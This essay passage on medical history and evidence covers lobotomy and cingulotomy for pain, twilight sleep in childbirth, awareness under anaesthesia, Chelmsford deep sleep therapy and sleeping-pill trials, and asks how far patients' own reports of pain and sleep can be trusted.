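Pain has a place, a quality and a strength, as in a strong burning in the left knee. It is also unpleasant, and people want it to stop. In ordinary life, the sensation can be strong without being very unpleasant, as when a runner doesn't much mind a fierce burn in the legs. *Cingulotomy for Intractable Pain* (2024) adds a third part, the "cognitive-evaluative", which covers what a person takes the pain to mean. For example, a twinge in the chest bothers someone more if they think it might be a heart attack.

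Freeman and Watts thought lobotomy worked mainly on this third part. They wrote in 1948 that patients could still feel pain and react to it, but were no longer distressed by anticipating it. *Prefrontal Lobotomy for the Relief of Intractable Pain* (Williams, 1949) quotes an earlier paper of theirs, which said that pain became bearable when "divorced from its implications", meaning the threat to the patient's security and the fear of disability and death. On this account, a woman with cancer would feel the same ache as before but no longer worry about what it meant.

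Pain is easier to measure than most mental distress because patients can rate separately how strong it is and how much it bothers them. A single rating is not enough to separate distress *D* from its weight *w* in the earlier formula. But if a patient rates both strength and bother at 8 before surgery, then strength at 8 and bother at 2 afterwards, *w* has apparently fallen to a quarter of its earlier value while *D* has stayed the same. This assumes that the patient can still report strength accurately, and it doesn't show whether the patient now gives less weight to pain alone or to everything.

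### Five patients in Cleveland

Williams described five people whom surgeons at the Cleveland Clinic had lobotomised for pain. One was a woman of 58 with a cancer of the ear that had eroded her skull. The day after the operation she was apathetic and incontinent and showed no concern about her condition. When asked directly, she said she was in pain, but she did not ask for sedatives. Six weeks later she spoke only when spoken to, made no complaints and said she had no pain. Her daughter thought the operation had been justified, even though nursing her was now harder, and Williams counted it as a success. It may have been, but she had stopped complaining about anything, so the absence of complaints about pain is little evidence of an effect on pain in particular.

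The best result was in a woman of 52 with nerve pain after shingles, a long depression and a growing dependence on barbiturates. Two months after surgery, she said that the pain persisted but did not trouble her. By November 1948, nineteen months after surgery, she had gained 25 pounds, slept normally, seemed in good spirits and no longer needed sedatives. Her weight gain is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on her opinion of the operation. Williams suspected that her main problem had always been psychological. If so, her recovery is better evidence about lobotomy for depression than about lobotomy for pain. When a psychologist tested her, she recognised her failures "without sensitivity". Perhaps failure in general had stopped bothering her, but Williams reports no test from before the operation.

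The most revealing outcome was that of a man in his fifties with a recurring pelvic tumour, because his wife wrote to the clinic about it. In the first days after surgery he denied having pain. He had been a heavy smoker but no longer asked for cigarettes, and he would eat any amount of food people gave him. The pain came back about three weeks after the operation, but in October 1947 his wife was still "deeply grateful". He ate and slept well, enjoyed visiting friends and played a difficult game of solitaire, but he had once sat for half a day with his shaving kit in his hand. She wrote that he was relaxed about all problems and rarely discussed business or current events, but was unhappy when he woke to find he had wet the bed.

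One of the doctors had told her that the patient might mention his pain but that it would not really bother him. She disagreed. He talked about it often, could sleep in only one position and moved from chair to chair for relief. By January he was drinking about a fifth of a gallon of whiskey a day, which she was sure he would give up if the pain stopped. He told his own doctor that the discomfort was "not at all severe" and that the whiskey helped him sleep without reducing the pain. He died that March. Williams judged the operation a moderate success and was especially pleased that the patient had not needed sedatives, which seems strange because the patient drank himself to sleep every night.

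Here the wife's observations were better evidence than the doctor's theory. She could not feel his pain, but she could see him changing chairs, which is hard to reconcile with the pain no longer mattering to him. His tumour was also growing, so the operation may have reduced how much he minded a given amount of pain while the amount kept increasing.

The other two patients show that lobotomy did not make everyone contented. A man in his sixties with pain around a missing eye had the operation on only one side of the brain. Five months later his pain was as bad as ever, and he and his family refused surgery on the other side. A woman of 62 with kidney cancer reported much less pain immediately after a transorbital lobotomy, but within five days she was complaining of "excruciating" pain. Surgeons then gave her the standard operation, but Williams published before its lasting effect was clear.

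### Complaints and requests for drugs

Howarth and Gardner, also in Cleveland, performed transorbital lobotomy on 25 people with advanced cancer. They rated the result good in 11, fair in five and poor in seven, and the other two died from complications. They rated a result good if the patient complained noticeably less and needed no sedation, or if drugs controlled the pain more easily than before. They rated it fair if the patient still needed moderate sedation but had a better "mental attitude".

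These measures don't depend on patients' opinions of the operation, but lobotomy could still distort them. Complaining and asking a nurse for morphine both take initiative, which lobotomy often reduced, so a patient in as much pain as before could complain less and request fewer drugs. Offering the drug at fixed times would help, though probably not with a patient who accepts whatever he is given, as the man with the pelvic tumour did with food. The seven patients with poor results still needed heavy sedation, which is evidence against the idea that the operation simply silenced people. But transorbital lobotomy was the milder procedure, and Howarth and Gardner chose it partly because it changed personality least.

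### Heat on the forehead

Laboratory tests avoid some of this difficulty because the patient doesn't have to volunteer a complaint. Chapman, Rose and Solomon applied measured amounts of heat to patients' foreheads and recorded how much made each patient wince and how much made them pull their head away. Patients tolerated less heat during the first year after surgery, although they should have tolerated more if lobotomy had made them indifferent to pain.

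The same researchers retested 13 of the original 23 patients 13 to 24 months after surgery for *A Follow-up Study of Motor Withdrawal Reaction to Heat Discomfort in Patients* (1950). Tolerance had moved back towards its level before surgery. The researchers could not adequately explain the original change or the later recovery, but speculated that the frontal lobes normally hold back the urge to withdraw and that another part of the brain takes over this job in time. The recovery is less certain than the first result because ten patients were not retested.

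Other observers also saw lobotomised patients wince at something as mild as a pin prick. This fits Freeman and Watts's account fairly well. Heat on the forehead hurts in the moment but has no frightening implications, while cancer pain has many, so a patient could stop dreading what pain implies and still flinch. But a flinch is weak evidence that someone minds the pain, since people pull away from a hot pan before they have had time to mind it.

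A later case shows more clearly that how a patient reacts to pain can differ from how much it bothers him. A man of 22 had surgery for obsessive-compulsive disorder that damaged fibres connecting the frontal lobes with deeper parts of the brain. Three days before the operation, and again five days and six months after it, he rated painful heat on his skin and held his hand in water at 1°C for as long as he could bear. Five days after surgery, he rated the heat as less intense and less unpleasant and described the cold water as less painful, but he took his hand out much sooner. By six months, his ratings and his endurance had largely returned to their levels before surgery.

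The man's ratings suggested that the operation relieved pain, but his stopwatch times suggested that it made pain worse. Both of his ratings fell, which also complicates the simple account that frontal surgery removes only the unpleasantness of pain and leaves the sensation unchanged. He was one patient and had no chronic pain, so his case can't settle how the operation affected people who had been suffering for years.

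### Smaller cuts in the cingulum

Surgeons later looked for smaller targets. One was the cingulum, a bundle of fibres that runs beneath the cingulate cortex on the inner surface of each half of the brain. In a cingulotomy, the surgeon destroys a small area at the front of the cingulum on both sides. According to *Neurosurgical Treatment of Pain* (2022), the operation's main aim is to correct the anxiety, depression and suffering that come with chronic pain, and it does not affect the perception of bodily pain itself.

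*Alteration of Intention and Self-Initiated Action Associated With Bilateral Anterior Cingulotomy* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 1999) reports tests of 18 patients at least a year after cingulotomy. All had chronic pain from injuries, mostly to the back or neck. The 20 controls came from the same hospital's pain clinic and had chosen treatment without surgery. On a scale from 0 to 10, the cingulotomy patients' average pain fell from 8.6 before surgery to 6.8 after, and their rating of how much the pain interfered with their lives fell from 9.5 to 4.3. Sixty-one per cent said the pain bothered them less, and two thirds said the operation had helped. Nearly all had taken opioid painkillers before surgery, and eight still took them.

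The strength of the pain fell by about a fifth and the interference by more than half, which is roughly what a lower weight on pain would produce. But pain may also interfere less with someone who attempts less, and these patients did seem to attempt less. The researchers counted each patient's unprompted remarks during half an hour of an interview. They also asked patients to draw as many different designs, and build as many different objects from a construction toy, as they could in five minutes. The cingulotomy patients did significantly worse than the controls on all three measures, though their intelligence, memory and language were no different.

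A surgeon who judged cingulotomy by how often patients brought up their pain would therefore overrate it. The patients' answers to direct questions deserve more trust, partly because they weren't all favorable. Nobody said the pain had gone, and a third did not report a benefit. If the operation had made patients content with everything, they would presumably have rated it more highly.

Another group of patients, who had cingulotomies between 1979 and 1996 for pain not caused by cancer, answered a questionnaire about the results. Of the 18 who replied, 72% said their pain had improved and 56% said the operation had been beneficial, but only 28% had gone back to work or their usual activities. Their answers agreed closely with their doctors' assessments, which is mildly reassuring, though doctors learn about pain largely by asking the patient.

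*Cingulotomy for Intractable Pain* pools earlier studies and reports significant relief in 67% of 224 patients, but pooling doesn't correct the flaws in those studies. *The cingulum bundle* (2018) notes that early work on cingulotomy often lacked formal assessment after surgery, suitable controls and any attempt to blind assessors. Cohen and Kaplan's team had controls but did not randomly assign patients to surgery, and both patients and examiners knew who had had it.

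It is also unclear how cingulotomy relieves pain. One explanation collected in *The cingulum* (2024) is that the operation interrupts the fibres that carry the unpleasant part of pain. Another is that patients become less able to fixate on their pain, are more easily distracted and gradually get used to it. The difference matters for judging the result, because the first mechanism could leave a person's other concerns alone, while the second suggests that the patient would also find it harder to dwell on an unpaid bill or a daughter's divorce.

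### Relief or loss

The case for taking patients at their word is that suffering consists in minding a sensation. A sensation that nobody minds does no harm in itself, however strong it is. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as an unpleasant experience, so a sensation that is no longer unpleasant is, strictly speaking, no longer pain, even if the patient still calls it that. On this view, lowering *w* was the treatment. Worry's value as a warning matters little here, because a person with a known and incurable cancer has already been warned.

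The case against lobotomy for pain is that it may have taken away patients' ability to mind anything. A patient who said the pain didn't bother them would then have been just as indifferent to the cancer, the soiled sheets and the family at the bedside. The operation would have spared them some suffering, but it would also have cost them most of what made their remaining months worth having and left them unable to notice the loss.

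A patient who reports feeling pain without minding it need not have brain damage. *The Hypnotic and Hypnotherapeutic Control of Severe Pain* (1951) describes telling hypnotised patients that no stimulus, however intense, could disturb them. They then reported feeling the same sensation without being bothered by it, and one woman gave birth to her first child this way. The paper compares this to a lobotomy, but calls the likeness superficial and limited to patients' visible reactions. Hypnotised people may also say what the hypnotist has suggested. Still, if the reports are even partly sincere, people can stop minding pain while their frontal lobes are intact.

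Evidence about the patient's other concerns would separate the two readings. If the operation lowered only the weight on pain, the patient should still be upset by bad news about a child, ask what will happen to the house and step back from a moving car. If it lowered every weight, these reactions should fade along with the complaints. Someone who knew the patient well would have to record these reactions before and after surgery. A baseline from before the illness would be better than one from just before surgery, because severe pain reduces interest in other people. A patient whose pain had eased should care more about the family than in the worst weeks, so even an unchanged level of interest could conceal a loss.

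None of these studies measured concern for family or danger in this way, and the nearest evidence is mixed. The woman with ear cancer showed no concern about anything. The man with the pelvic tumour lost interest in business and the news but was still ashamed of wetting the bed and still enjoyed his friends. Cohen, Paul and colleagues (2001), in *Emotional and Personality Changes Following Cingulotomy*, found that pain patients were less tense and less angry after cingulotomy than they had been before it, and than patients who had not had the operation. This could be because they were in less pain, which would make most people calmer. But tension was also correlated with performance on the tests of attention and initiative, which suggests that the damage to the cingulum may have affected mood more directly.

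Hornak, Bramham and colleagues (2003) studied people with surgical damage to different parts of the frontal lobes. They found that damage to the anterior cingulate region on just one side could markedly change how a person felt, and could also make them worse at recognising emotion in other people's faces and voices. A patient with that impairment might love his wife as much as ever but fail to see that she was frightened. Researchers would learn this from her account of him, not from his rating of his own pain.

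The balance also depends on how long the patient has to live. Howarth and Gardner reserved transorbital lobotomy mostly for people with a few months left, because its effect on pain might not last. Such patients also have less time to be harmed by poor planning or missed warnings. A 45-year-old with a bad back has decades in which to lose a job or ignore a new illness, so the same reduction in concern could do far more harm.

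## Twilight sleep and forgotten pain in childbirth

Patients who had a lobotomy for pain could often still describe the pain, even if it bothered them less. Many women given twilight sleep, a drug treatment that became fashionable for childbirth in the 1910s, could not describe their pain afterward because they did not remember it. A woman might groan through each contraction and answer the doctor's questions, then wake the next morning unaware that she had given birth. If asked about the pain, she would honestly say she knew of none.

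The treatment combined morphine, which relieves pain, with scopolamine, a plant extract that stops people forming new memories. Richard von Steinbüchel, a doctor in Graz, proposed the mixture in 1902 to reduce pain in labour, and regarded the memory loss as a side effect. Carl Gauss, who worked under Bernhardt Krönig at the women's clinic in Freiburg, made the memory loss the aim. Hellman, a New York obstetrician, reports in the 1915 review *Amnesia and Analgesia in Parturition (Twilight Sleep)* that Gauss welcomed pain relief but judged success by whether the mother forgot.

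### Dosing by memory

Hellman explains the Freiburg procedure for American doctors. The doctor waited until contractions were strong and regular, then put the woman in a quiet, dark room, ideally with her eyes covered and her ears plugged. The first injection contained about 16 milligrams of morphine and 0.4 milligrams of scopolamine. The second, given 45 minutes to an hour later, contained a third as much scopolamine and no morphine, as did all the later ones. To time these later injections, the doctor tested the woman's memory every ten or fifteen minutes. He showed her an object or took her temperature, and a few minutes later pretended to do it again. If she remembered the first time, she needed another dose. An ordinary labour took three to seven injections.

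Doctors had a medical reason to aim for forgetfulness. Mansfield, who spent six weeks at the Freiburg clinic, reported in 1908 that trying to remove all pain risked an overdose, so doctors should give almost no attention to pain relief and rely on the memory test. Gauss had found that he could abolish memory with only slightly more of the drugs than earlier doctors had used to dull pain.

The drugs did not affect earlier memories, unlike electroconvulsive therapy, which can erase some of them. Gauss thought that events in the delivery room entered the woman's consciousness but did not leave a lasting impression. Some women said "Thank God, it is all over" as the baby came out, and a little later did not know that they had given birth.

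A loud noise, a flash of light or the pain of the baby's head emerging could leave what Gauss called an "island of memory". A woman might piece together the whole labour from several islands and refuse to believe she had slept through any of it. Hellman wrote that the treatment had then failed from the woman's point of view. Staff took the baby to another room as soon as it was born, in case its crying created another island. The treatment could therefore count as a success for one woman and a failure for another who had been in equal pain, depending on what they remembered.

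Gauss reported distinct amnesia in 76% of his first 500 cases, and much less pain without amnesia in another 18%. His younger colleague Siegel later tried a simpler version, with set doses at set times and no memory test, and reported complete amnesia in 88% of 220 successive births. Siegel's version did at least as well by Gauss's own criterion, though it involved less attention to each woman. Hellman thought the simpler version would kill people because staff would give the next dose without checking the mother or the baby's heartbeat. Counting the women who remembered nothing would not have revealed that danger, or how much pain the women felt between doses.

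### The mothers who recommended it

Most American women first heard of twilight sleep from "Painless Childbirth", an article by Marguerite Tracy and Constance Leupp in the June 1914 issue of McClure's, a popular monthly magazine. It described a clinic in Freiburg where women had babies "safely and absolutely without pain". *Patient's Orders* (Lindenbaum, 2018), a history of the American campaign, quotes the article's account of mothers who fell asleep when their pains began and woke "happy and animated" to find a baby already washed and dressed. One mother said she would have her next child in Freiburg even if she had to walk there from California.

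Mrs Francis X. Carmody was the first woman to go to Freiburg because of the article. She had an injection at about six in the evening and remembered nothing more until seven in the morning. She thought the baby might come the next day, so she decided to get dressed and go back to her lodgings. When the nurses brought her the baby, she thought it was someone else's and that they were trying to console her. Back in America she told audiences that twilight sleep was wonderful but they would have to fight for it, because most doctors opposed it.

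Carmody could reliably describe how the clinic had treated her and how well she felt afterwards, but she knew no more than her audience about the night of the birth.

In January 1915, supporters founded the National Twilight Sleep Association. They lectured, answered thousands of letters and spoke in department stores, "between the marked-down suits and the table linen". They also published a list of doctors who offered the treatment and planned a blacklist of those who refused. *Hanna Rion and The Weekly Dispatch's twilight sleep crusade* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the leaders were suffragists who borrowed many of the suffrage movement's tactics. The campaign started later in Britain, where Rion, an American writer living in Cornwall, promoted the treatment in a weekly newspaper column from June to October 1916.

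The campaigners had good reason to distrust doctors about labour pain. For decades many doctors had called it natural or even beneficial. When they did give ether or chloroform, they usually waited for the pushing stage, although Lindenbaum notes that many women find the hours before it worse. Mrs Stewart, who gave birth in Freiburg before the McClure's article, told Gauss that she had an awfully bad pain, and he agreed that she did. She wrote that no doctor had ever admitted it before, and that she was happy before the drugs had done anything. She was also up and walking on the second day, when many American doctors kept new mothers flat in bed for nine. These were real improvements that she could remember perfectly well, but another clinic could have offered them without scopolamine.

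The drugs also relieved some pain. The best evidence comes from women who remembered their labours. Amnesia was partial or absent in 21 of Hellman's own 66 cases, and Hellman recorded marked pain relief in 18 of those 21. One woman felt her child being born, asked for it and insisted that she had no pain. Hellman favoured the method and was rarely present at these births, so the figure may be too high. A British doctor, Giuseppi, reported at least some relief in 30 of 37 women. Morphine is a powerful painkiller, so forgetting is unlikely to explain all of the reported relief.

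### What other people saw

Observers described women under twilight sleep who screamed and threw themselves about. *Margarete Sandelowski, Pain, Pleasure, and American Childbirth*, a review of Sandelowski's history, describes mothers who thrashed irrationally during contractions and slept deeply in between. Gauss held women to a padded bed with leather straps, according to *The Use of Morphine and Scopolamine to Induce Twilight Sleep*. In Chicago, Bertha Van Hoosen, one of the method's keenest supporters, designed a crib with screens around it to stop women throwing themselves on the floor. She also designed a gown whose sleeves formed one continuous tube to keep their hands out of the way.

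Hellman called this restlessness one of the most unpleasant complications because it made a clean delivery difficult. In two cases the staff had to stop the drugs because they could not control the woman. But Hellman assured readers that restlessness did not affect the result, since the patient would wake up unaware that she had been restless. One woman who had eighteen injections was so restless that staff struggled to keep the delivery sterile, and Hellman recorded her amnesia as "perfect".

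In Berlin, Hocheisen tried the drugs on 100 women and disliked the results. He conceded that the vomiting, hallucinations and restlessness were minor for the patient. The onlookers, who had expected a painless birth and a deep sleep, found the sight unpleasant. He did not follow Gauss's technique and noted amnesia in only six cases, so presumably many of his patients could remember what had happened to them.

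A woman could scream and thrash without being in agony. Scopolamine can cause delirium by itself, and Lindenbaum points out that much of the noise women make while pushing is involuntary. Gauss also questioned women during labour, and the more intelligent ones, as Hellman puts it, admitted that they were suffering little. Their answers are better evidence than anything they could have said the next day, but they were drugged and talking to the doctor who had drugged them. Some women were probably in severe pain, some delirious and some fairly comfortable. Nearly all the women whose treatment was successful would have given the same report afterwards.

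### Fifty American obstetricians

For his 1915 book, Hellman sent a questionnaire to about 120 members of the American College of Surgeons who were interested in obstetrics, and 50 replied. Twenty-six had tried the Freiburg method, in one to 250 cases each, and 21 of them intended to continue. Fifteen had seen no harm to the mother during labour, while five had. Eighteen thought the drugs lengthened the pushing stage.

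The answers about babies were more worrying. Of the 26 respondents, twelve reported newborns who were slow to breathe or short of oxygen, six had seen no harm, and seven left the question blank. Two doctors had each seen a stillbirth that they blamed on a combination of long labour, forceps and the drugs.

Hellman admitted that the replies proved little. Supporters may have been more likely to answer, and more than half of the doctors did not. He asked about the length of labour, the mother's mental state, her milk, the baby and whether the method was suitable for use at home, but not whether the women had seemed to be in pain or whether anyone had needed to hold them down. The doctors could remember the births, so they could have reported what the mothers could not remember.

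### Why doctors gave it up

Large American hospitals began dropping twilight sleep by the end of 1915, mostly because of harms that other people could see. Babies were born blue and struggling to breathe, labours dragged on, and delirious women needed several people to restrain them. The campaign's success made these problems worse, because patients demanded the treatment from doctors who had never learned the Freiburg technique. Proper treatment also required a doctor or nurse to stay with one woman for hours. In 1922 a doctor told a McClure's reporter that the method took too much time and care.

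Carmody died in childbirth in August 1915, after having twilight sleep again. Taylor reports that her husband and doctors attributed the death to a haemorrhage unconnected with the drugs. Her death still damaged the movement, and one of her neighbours started a campaign against the treatment.

Scopolamine itself remained in use in American delivery rooms, usually mixed with other drugs, until the 1960s. Felton's *Twilight Sleep* reports that by then the complaints included burn marks from restraints, which journalists exposed. In 1958 the Ladies' Home Journal published nurses' accounts of what the drugs did, according to Romper's *What Is Twilight Sleep During Birth*. Nurses were well placed to describe the effects because they had been present and had not taken the drugs.

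### Does forgotten pain count?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished between the experiencing self, which lives through each moment, and the remembering self, which looks back and decides whether to do the same again. *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments* (Redelmeier and Kahneman, 1996) showed that their assessments can differ even when patients remember what happened. Patients rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy and judged the total pain afterwards. The later judgement depended mainly on the worst moment and the last three minutes. The procedures took between 4 and 67 minutes, but patients did not remember the long ones as especially bad.

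People remember the pain of a procedure roughly as the average of its worst and final moments, so they may prefer one that hurts more in total. Suppose a procedure hurts at 4 out of 10 for five minutes and then at 8 for another five. The minute-by-minute total is 60. If the doctor then leaves the instrument still for five more minutes, at a pain of 2, the total rises to 70, but the average of the worst and final moments falls from 8 to 5. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman tested this idea in a randomised trial of 682 colonoscopy patients, reported in 2003. Those whose procedure ended with a few extra minutes of mild discomfort remembered it as less painful.

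Twilight sleep is the extreme case, because the woman remembers no pain, however much she felt in total. In the formula from the first section, *f* returns the same value for every *W*. Waiting for the drugs to wear off does not help, because even when her judgement has fully recovered, she has no memory of the pain to judge.

A woman who remembers nothing of her labour does not relive it or dread the next one. In surgical patients, remembering being awake during an operation can lead to nightmares, anxiety, symptoms of post-traumatic stress and sometimes suicide, according to Tamire, Demelash and colleagues (2019), in *Magnitude and Associated Factors of Awareness with Recall under General Anesthesia*. Preventing such consequences is a good reason to give an amnesic drug.

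Forgetting pain is not the same as preventing it. If forgetting made pain harmless, there would have been no point in giving women morphine, and no reason to be gentle with someone who was sure to forget. Some hospital staff apparently reasoned this way. Lindenbaum describes doctors who found it easier to ignore women's screams because the women would not remember screaming, and who saw no need to comfort them.

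In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines that you wake up in hospital, unsure which of two patients you are. One had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday and has forgotten it. The other will have one hour of it later today and will then forget it too. Most people hope to be the first patient, even though that means far more pain. Parfit used the case to show that we care less about our past pain than about our future pain. It also suggests that forgetting doesn't make pain harmless, because otherwise nobody would mind the hour still to come. If people disregard pain simply because it is past, a mother's lack of concern about yesterday's labour is weak evidence that the labour was not bad.

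Kahneman asked people to imagine an operation in which they would scream and beg the surgeon to stop, and then lose all memory of it. Many were surprisingly indifferent. He felt pity for his suffering self, but no more than he would feel for a stranger in pain. His reaction doesn't justify ignoring the pain, since a stranger's pain also matters.

A woman who understood all this could still reasonably choose twilight sleep for some relief during labor and no bad memories afterward. But McClure's had promised painless childbirth, and by April 1915 Rongy, a New York supporter of the method, felt the need to stress to fellow doctors that it produced amnesia, not an absence of pain. In what Hellman called "a very successful case", the patient was furious to learn that she had been given twilight sleep, which she had never wanted. She had signed a permission form, evidently without understanding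 it.

### Sedation and surgery today

Doctors now often sedate patients for colonoscopies and similar procedures with midazolam, which also blocks new memories. In 2008, McQuaid and Laine pooled randomised trials of sedation for these procedures and found that patients given midazolam remembered less and were more often satisfied than those given diazepam, an older sedative. They may have been more comfortable at the time, or they may have forgotten more of the discomfort. Diazepam tends to hurt when injected, which could also explain part of the difference. A satisfaction form filled in afterwards can't separate these explanations. Sleeping pills that blur the memory of lying awake raise the same problem.

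Not all patients welcome amnesia. *Awake intubation creates feelings of being in a vulnerable situation* reports interviews with people who had a breathing tube put down their throat while awake. One woman compared it to childbirth, because you forget how nasty it was and would do it again if you had to. But one man said the worst part was that he remembered nothing between going to hospital and being home again. The review of Sandelowski's book mentions women who found struggling towards consciousness during twilight sleep worse than pain.

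General anaesthesia is supposed to prevent both the experience and the memory of surgery, and researchers can check whether it prevents the experience. Surgical patients often receive a drug that paralyses the muscles, so they could not move even if awake. In the isolated forearm technique, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around the upper arm before giving this drug, to keep the drug out of the forearm. The hand can still move, and a patient who squeezes it when the anaesthetist asks has heard and understood the request.

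The review *General Anesthesia* reports that about 5% of patients respond to a command just after the breathing tube goes in, and that these episodes rarely leave a conscious memory but may leave an unconscious trace. The figure comes from Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues (2017), who found that 12 of 260 patients responded. Following a command does not show that someone is suffering, so the researchers asked those who responded to squeeze again if they were in pain, and five did. In 2023, Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues reported a higher rate, 11%, among 338 adults aged 18 to 40. Women responded about twice as often as men.

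Asking patients after surgery gives much lower rates. Tamire and colleagues cite a 0.1 to 0.2% rate of remembered awareness among low-risk patients. Hospital records give lower rates still. *Retrospective analysis of cases of intraoperative awareness* found seven cases in a large health system's records of 647,009 general anaesthetics, or about one in 92,000. At least three of the seven patients had received midazolam beforehand, so the drug does not guarantee forgetting.

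These rates measure different things, and the forearm studies test patients during a brief, stimulating moment when they are especially likely to wake. Even so, a hospital that relied on its records would conclude that patients almost never wake during surgery, even though about one in nine young adults can respond if an anaesthetist asks them at that moment. Asking at the time also helps doctors improve the treatment. In the 2023 study, patients whose anaesthetic ran continuously before the tube went in were less likely to respond than those who had received only the initial dose.

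## Sleep cures, sleeping pills and tranquillisers

Some psychiatrists have used unconsciousness itself as a treatment. From 1920 the Swiss psychiatrist Jakob Klaesi used barbiturates, a family of strong sedatives, to keep patients with schizophrenia asleep for days at a time. He hoped they would wake calmer and more responsive to psychotherapy. Other hospitals adopted the method, and some of the lobotomy patients in Robin's study had also received it.

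Calmness is a poor measure of whether a sleep cure worked, because barbiturates calm almost anyone until they wear off, and sedated patients are easier for ward staff to manage. As with lobotomy, doctors needed to compare treated patients with similar untreated ones, but here they also had to wait until the sedation had ended.

### Deep sleep at Chelmsford

In 1963 the psychiatrist Harry Bailey began using prolonged sleep at Chelmsford, a small private hospital in Sydney. The Federal Court of Australia's *Herron v HarperCollins Publishers Australia Pty Ltd (No 3)* (2020), a judgment in a defamation case over a book chapter about the hospital, describes the routine. Nurses gave patients enough barbiturate to make them deeply unconscious, fed them through a tube in the nose and dosed them again when they began to wake. This could go on for ten days. While they were unconscious, patients also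 had electroconvulsive therapy, in which an electric current triggers a seizure. On appeal, *Herron v HarperCollins Publishers Australia Pty Ltd* (2022) found one of the doctors entitled to a new trial, so the earlier judgment is useful as an account of the evidence but is not a standing legal finding.

A Royal Commission investigated the hospital from 1988 to 1990 and heard 297 witnesses. *Chelmsford and its aftermath* (Ellard, 1991) summarised the commission's 15-volume report for other psychiatrists. Records survived for about 1,100 patients whom Bailey and a few associates had treated up to 1979. Twenty-four of them died from the treatment, 16 before the age of 50. Others suffered brain damage, convulsions, pneumonia or fractures. Twelve psychiatrists who reviewed the documents thought almost every patient had been in some danger of dying.

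According to the book at issue in the defamation case, Bailey claimed that the treatment succeeded in 85% of cases but had no credible evidence for the figure. RANZCP's *Deep sleep therapy*, a statement by the Australian and New Zealand college of psychiatrists, lists conditions the treatment was used for, from schizophrenia and depression to addiction and obesity. Ellard saw no particular connection between a patient's diagnosis and the treatment. A single success rate means little across such different problems, since recovering from schizophrenia and losing weight are different outcomes. The college's view is that nobody ever showed the treatment to work for any of these conditions.

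Patients could not object while unconscious, and the court inferred in its 2020 judgment that nobody had told them of the dangers beforehand. Some woke with permanent amnesia. When a patient died, the family had to rely on the death certificate, and Bailey signed 17 that were probably false. Coroners investigated only four of the 24 deaths, according to the Dictionary of Sydney's *Royal Commission into the former Chelmsford Private Hospital and Mental Health Services*.

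Some survivors did protest. Barry Hart, an actor and gym owner, went to Chelmsford with anxiety and, by the book's account, refused to sign a form permitting electric shocks. Staff gave him a pill to calm his nerves, and he spent the next ten days unconscious. His complaint made the front page of The Sydney Morning Herald in November 1975, and a jury later awarded him $60,000 for false imprisonment, assault and battery. But the treatment continued for more than three years after the story appeared.

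Staff at the hospital did more to stop it. Some nurses had become worried by the mid-1970s. One secretly photocopied medical records, and in 1978 the Church of Scientology, a long-standing opponent of psychiatry, passed them to the state's Attorney-General. That November a psychiatrist who also used the hospital insisted that either he or Bailey leave, and Bailey left. Ellard concluded that a lack of complaints from a large region does not mean that nothing is wrong there. Stengel had made a similar point about lobotomy patients nearly forty years earlier.

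Patients' impaired judgement explains only part of what happened at Chelmsford. Amnesia must have weakened some patients' testimony, but many had no chance to judge the treatment, and those who complained seem to have judged it correctly. Bailey had taken none of the drugs, but Ellard thought Bailey could convince himself of anything that suited him.

### Sleeping pills and sleep recordings

From the 1960s, doctors replaced barbiturates with benzodiazepines, the family of drugs that includes Valium. Mendelson (2022), in *Looking back at a life in sleep research*, recalls that as few as ten doses of a barbiturate sleeping pill could kill, and that benzodiazepines were the most widely prescribed medicines in the United States from 1969 to 1982. Many people now instead take *Z-drugs*, such as zolpidem and zopiclone, which act on the same brain receptor.

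People judge their own sleep poorly because they are unconscious for most of it. They have to estimate how long they slept from what they remember of being awake. Researchers can check these estimates with *polysomnography*, an overnight recording of brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity.

In *Effectiveness of non-benzodiazepine hypnotics in treatment of adult insomnia* (2012), Huedo-Medina, Kirsch and colleagues pooled 13 randomised trials of Z-drugs, with 4,378 participants. They took the trials from the files of the US Food and Drug Administration, which are less likely to leave out disappointing results because drug companies have to send the agency their unpublished trials too. Patients on the pills fell asleep 22 minutes sooner than those on placebo according to sleep recordings, but only seven minutes sooner according to the patients' own reports. If the pills made people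 exaggerate their sleep, the reported gain should have been larger than the recorded one.

The seven-minute figure came from only two comparisons and was not statistically significant. The researchers could include more trials by expressing the effects in standard units, and in those units the drugs reduced recorded and reported time to fall asleep by almost the same amount (0.36 and 0.33). So there is no sign in the trials that patients exaggerated how quickly they fell asleep, but too few trials reported total sleep to show much about the whole night.

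Other pooled recordings suggest that the pills add little to total sleep time. *Hypnotic drug risks of mortality, infection, depression, and cancer*, a review that argues against sleeping pills, cites an analysis by Buscemi and colleagues in which people taking Z-drugs fell asleep 12 minutes sooner and slept 11 minutes longer. The 11 minutes could have been due to chance, even though most of the zolpidem trials used at least twice the starting dose regulators now recommend for most patients.

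Dummy pills can also make people overestimate how much their sleep has improved. Huedo-Medina and colleagues cite an analysis by Belanger and colleagues of the untreated and placebo groups in 34 insomnia studies. People on placebo reported sleeping 31 minutes more than before, while recordings showed a gain of 18 minutes. People on a waiting list reported a gain of seven minutes, while recordings showed ten. This comparison is across different studies, but it suggests that some exaggeration comes from expecting a pill to work, even without a sedative.

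### One night with zopiclone and one without

The clearest comparison comes from a small Dutch driving experiment, *Residual effects of zopiclone 7.5 mg on highway driving performance* (Leufkens, Ramaekers and colleagues, 2014). It included 48 people aged 52 to 71: 16 with insomnia who took sleeping pills at least four nights a week, 16 with insomnia who took them rarely or never, and 16 who slept well. Everyone spent one night on zopiclone and another on a placebo, in random order, without knowing which was which. The researchers recorded their sleep and asked them about it in the morning.

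| Group | Minutes of sleep reported: placebo, then zopiclone | Minutes of sleep recorded: placebo, then zopiclone |
|---|---|---|
| Insomnia, regular pill users | 241, 355 (+114) | 343, 372 (+29) |
| Insomnia, rare or no use | 291, 403 (+112) | 386, 414 (+28) |
| Good sleepers | 385, 419 (+34) | 381, 423 (+42) |

People with insomnia reported about four times as much extra sleep as the recordings showed, while good sleepers reported slightly less than they had gained. Regular users of sleeping pills had stopped taking their usual pills three nights before each test, so withdrawal may have made their placebo night unusually bad. But withdrawal can't explain most of the exaggeration, because people with insomnia who rarely or never took pills exaggerated just as much.

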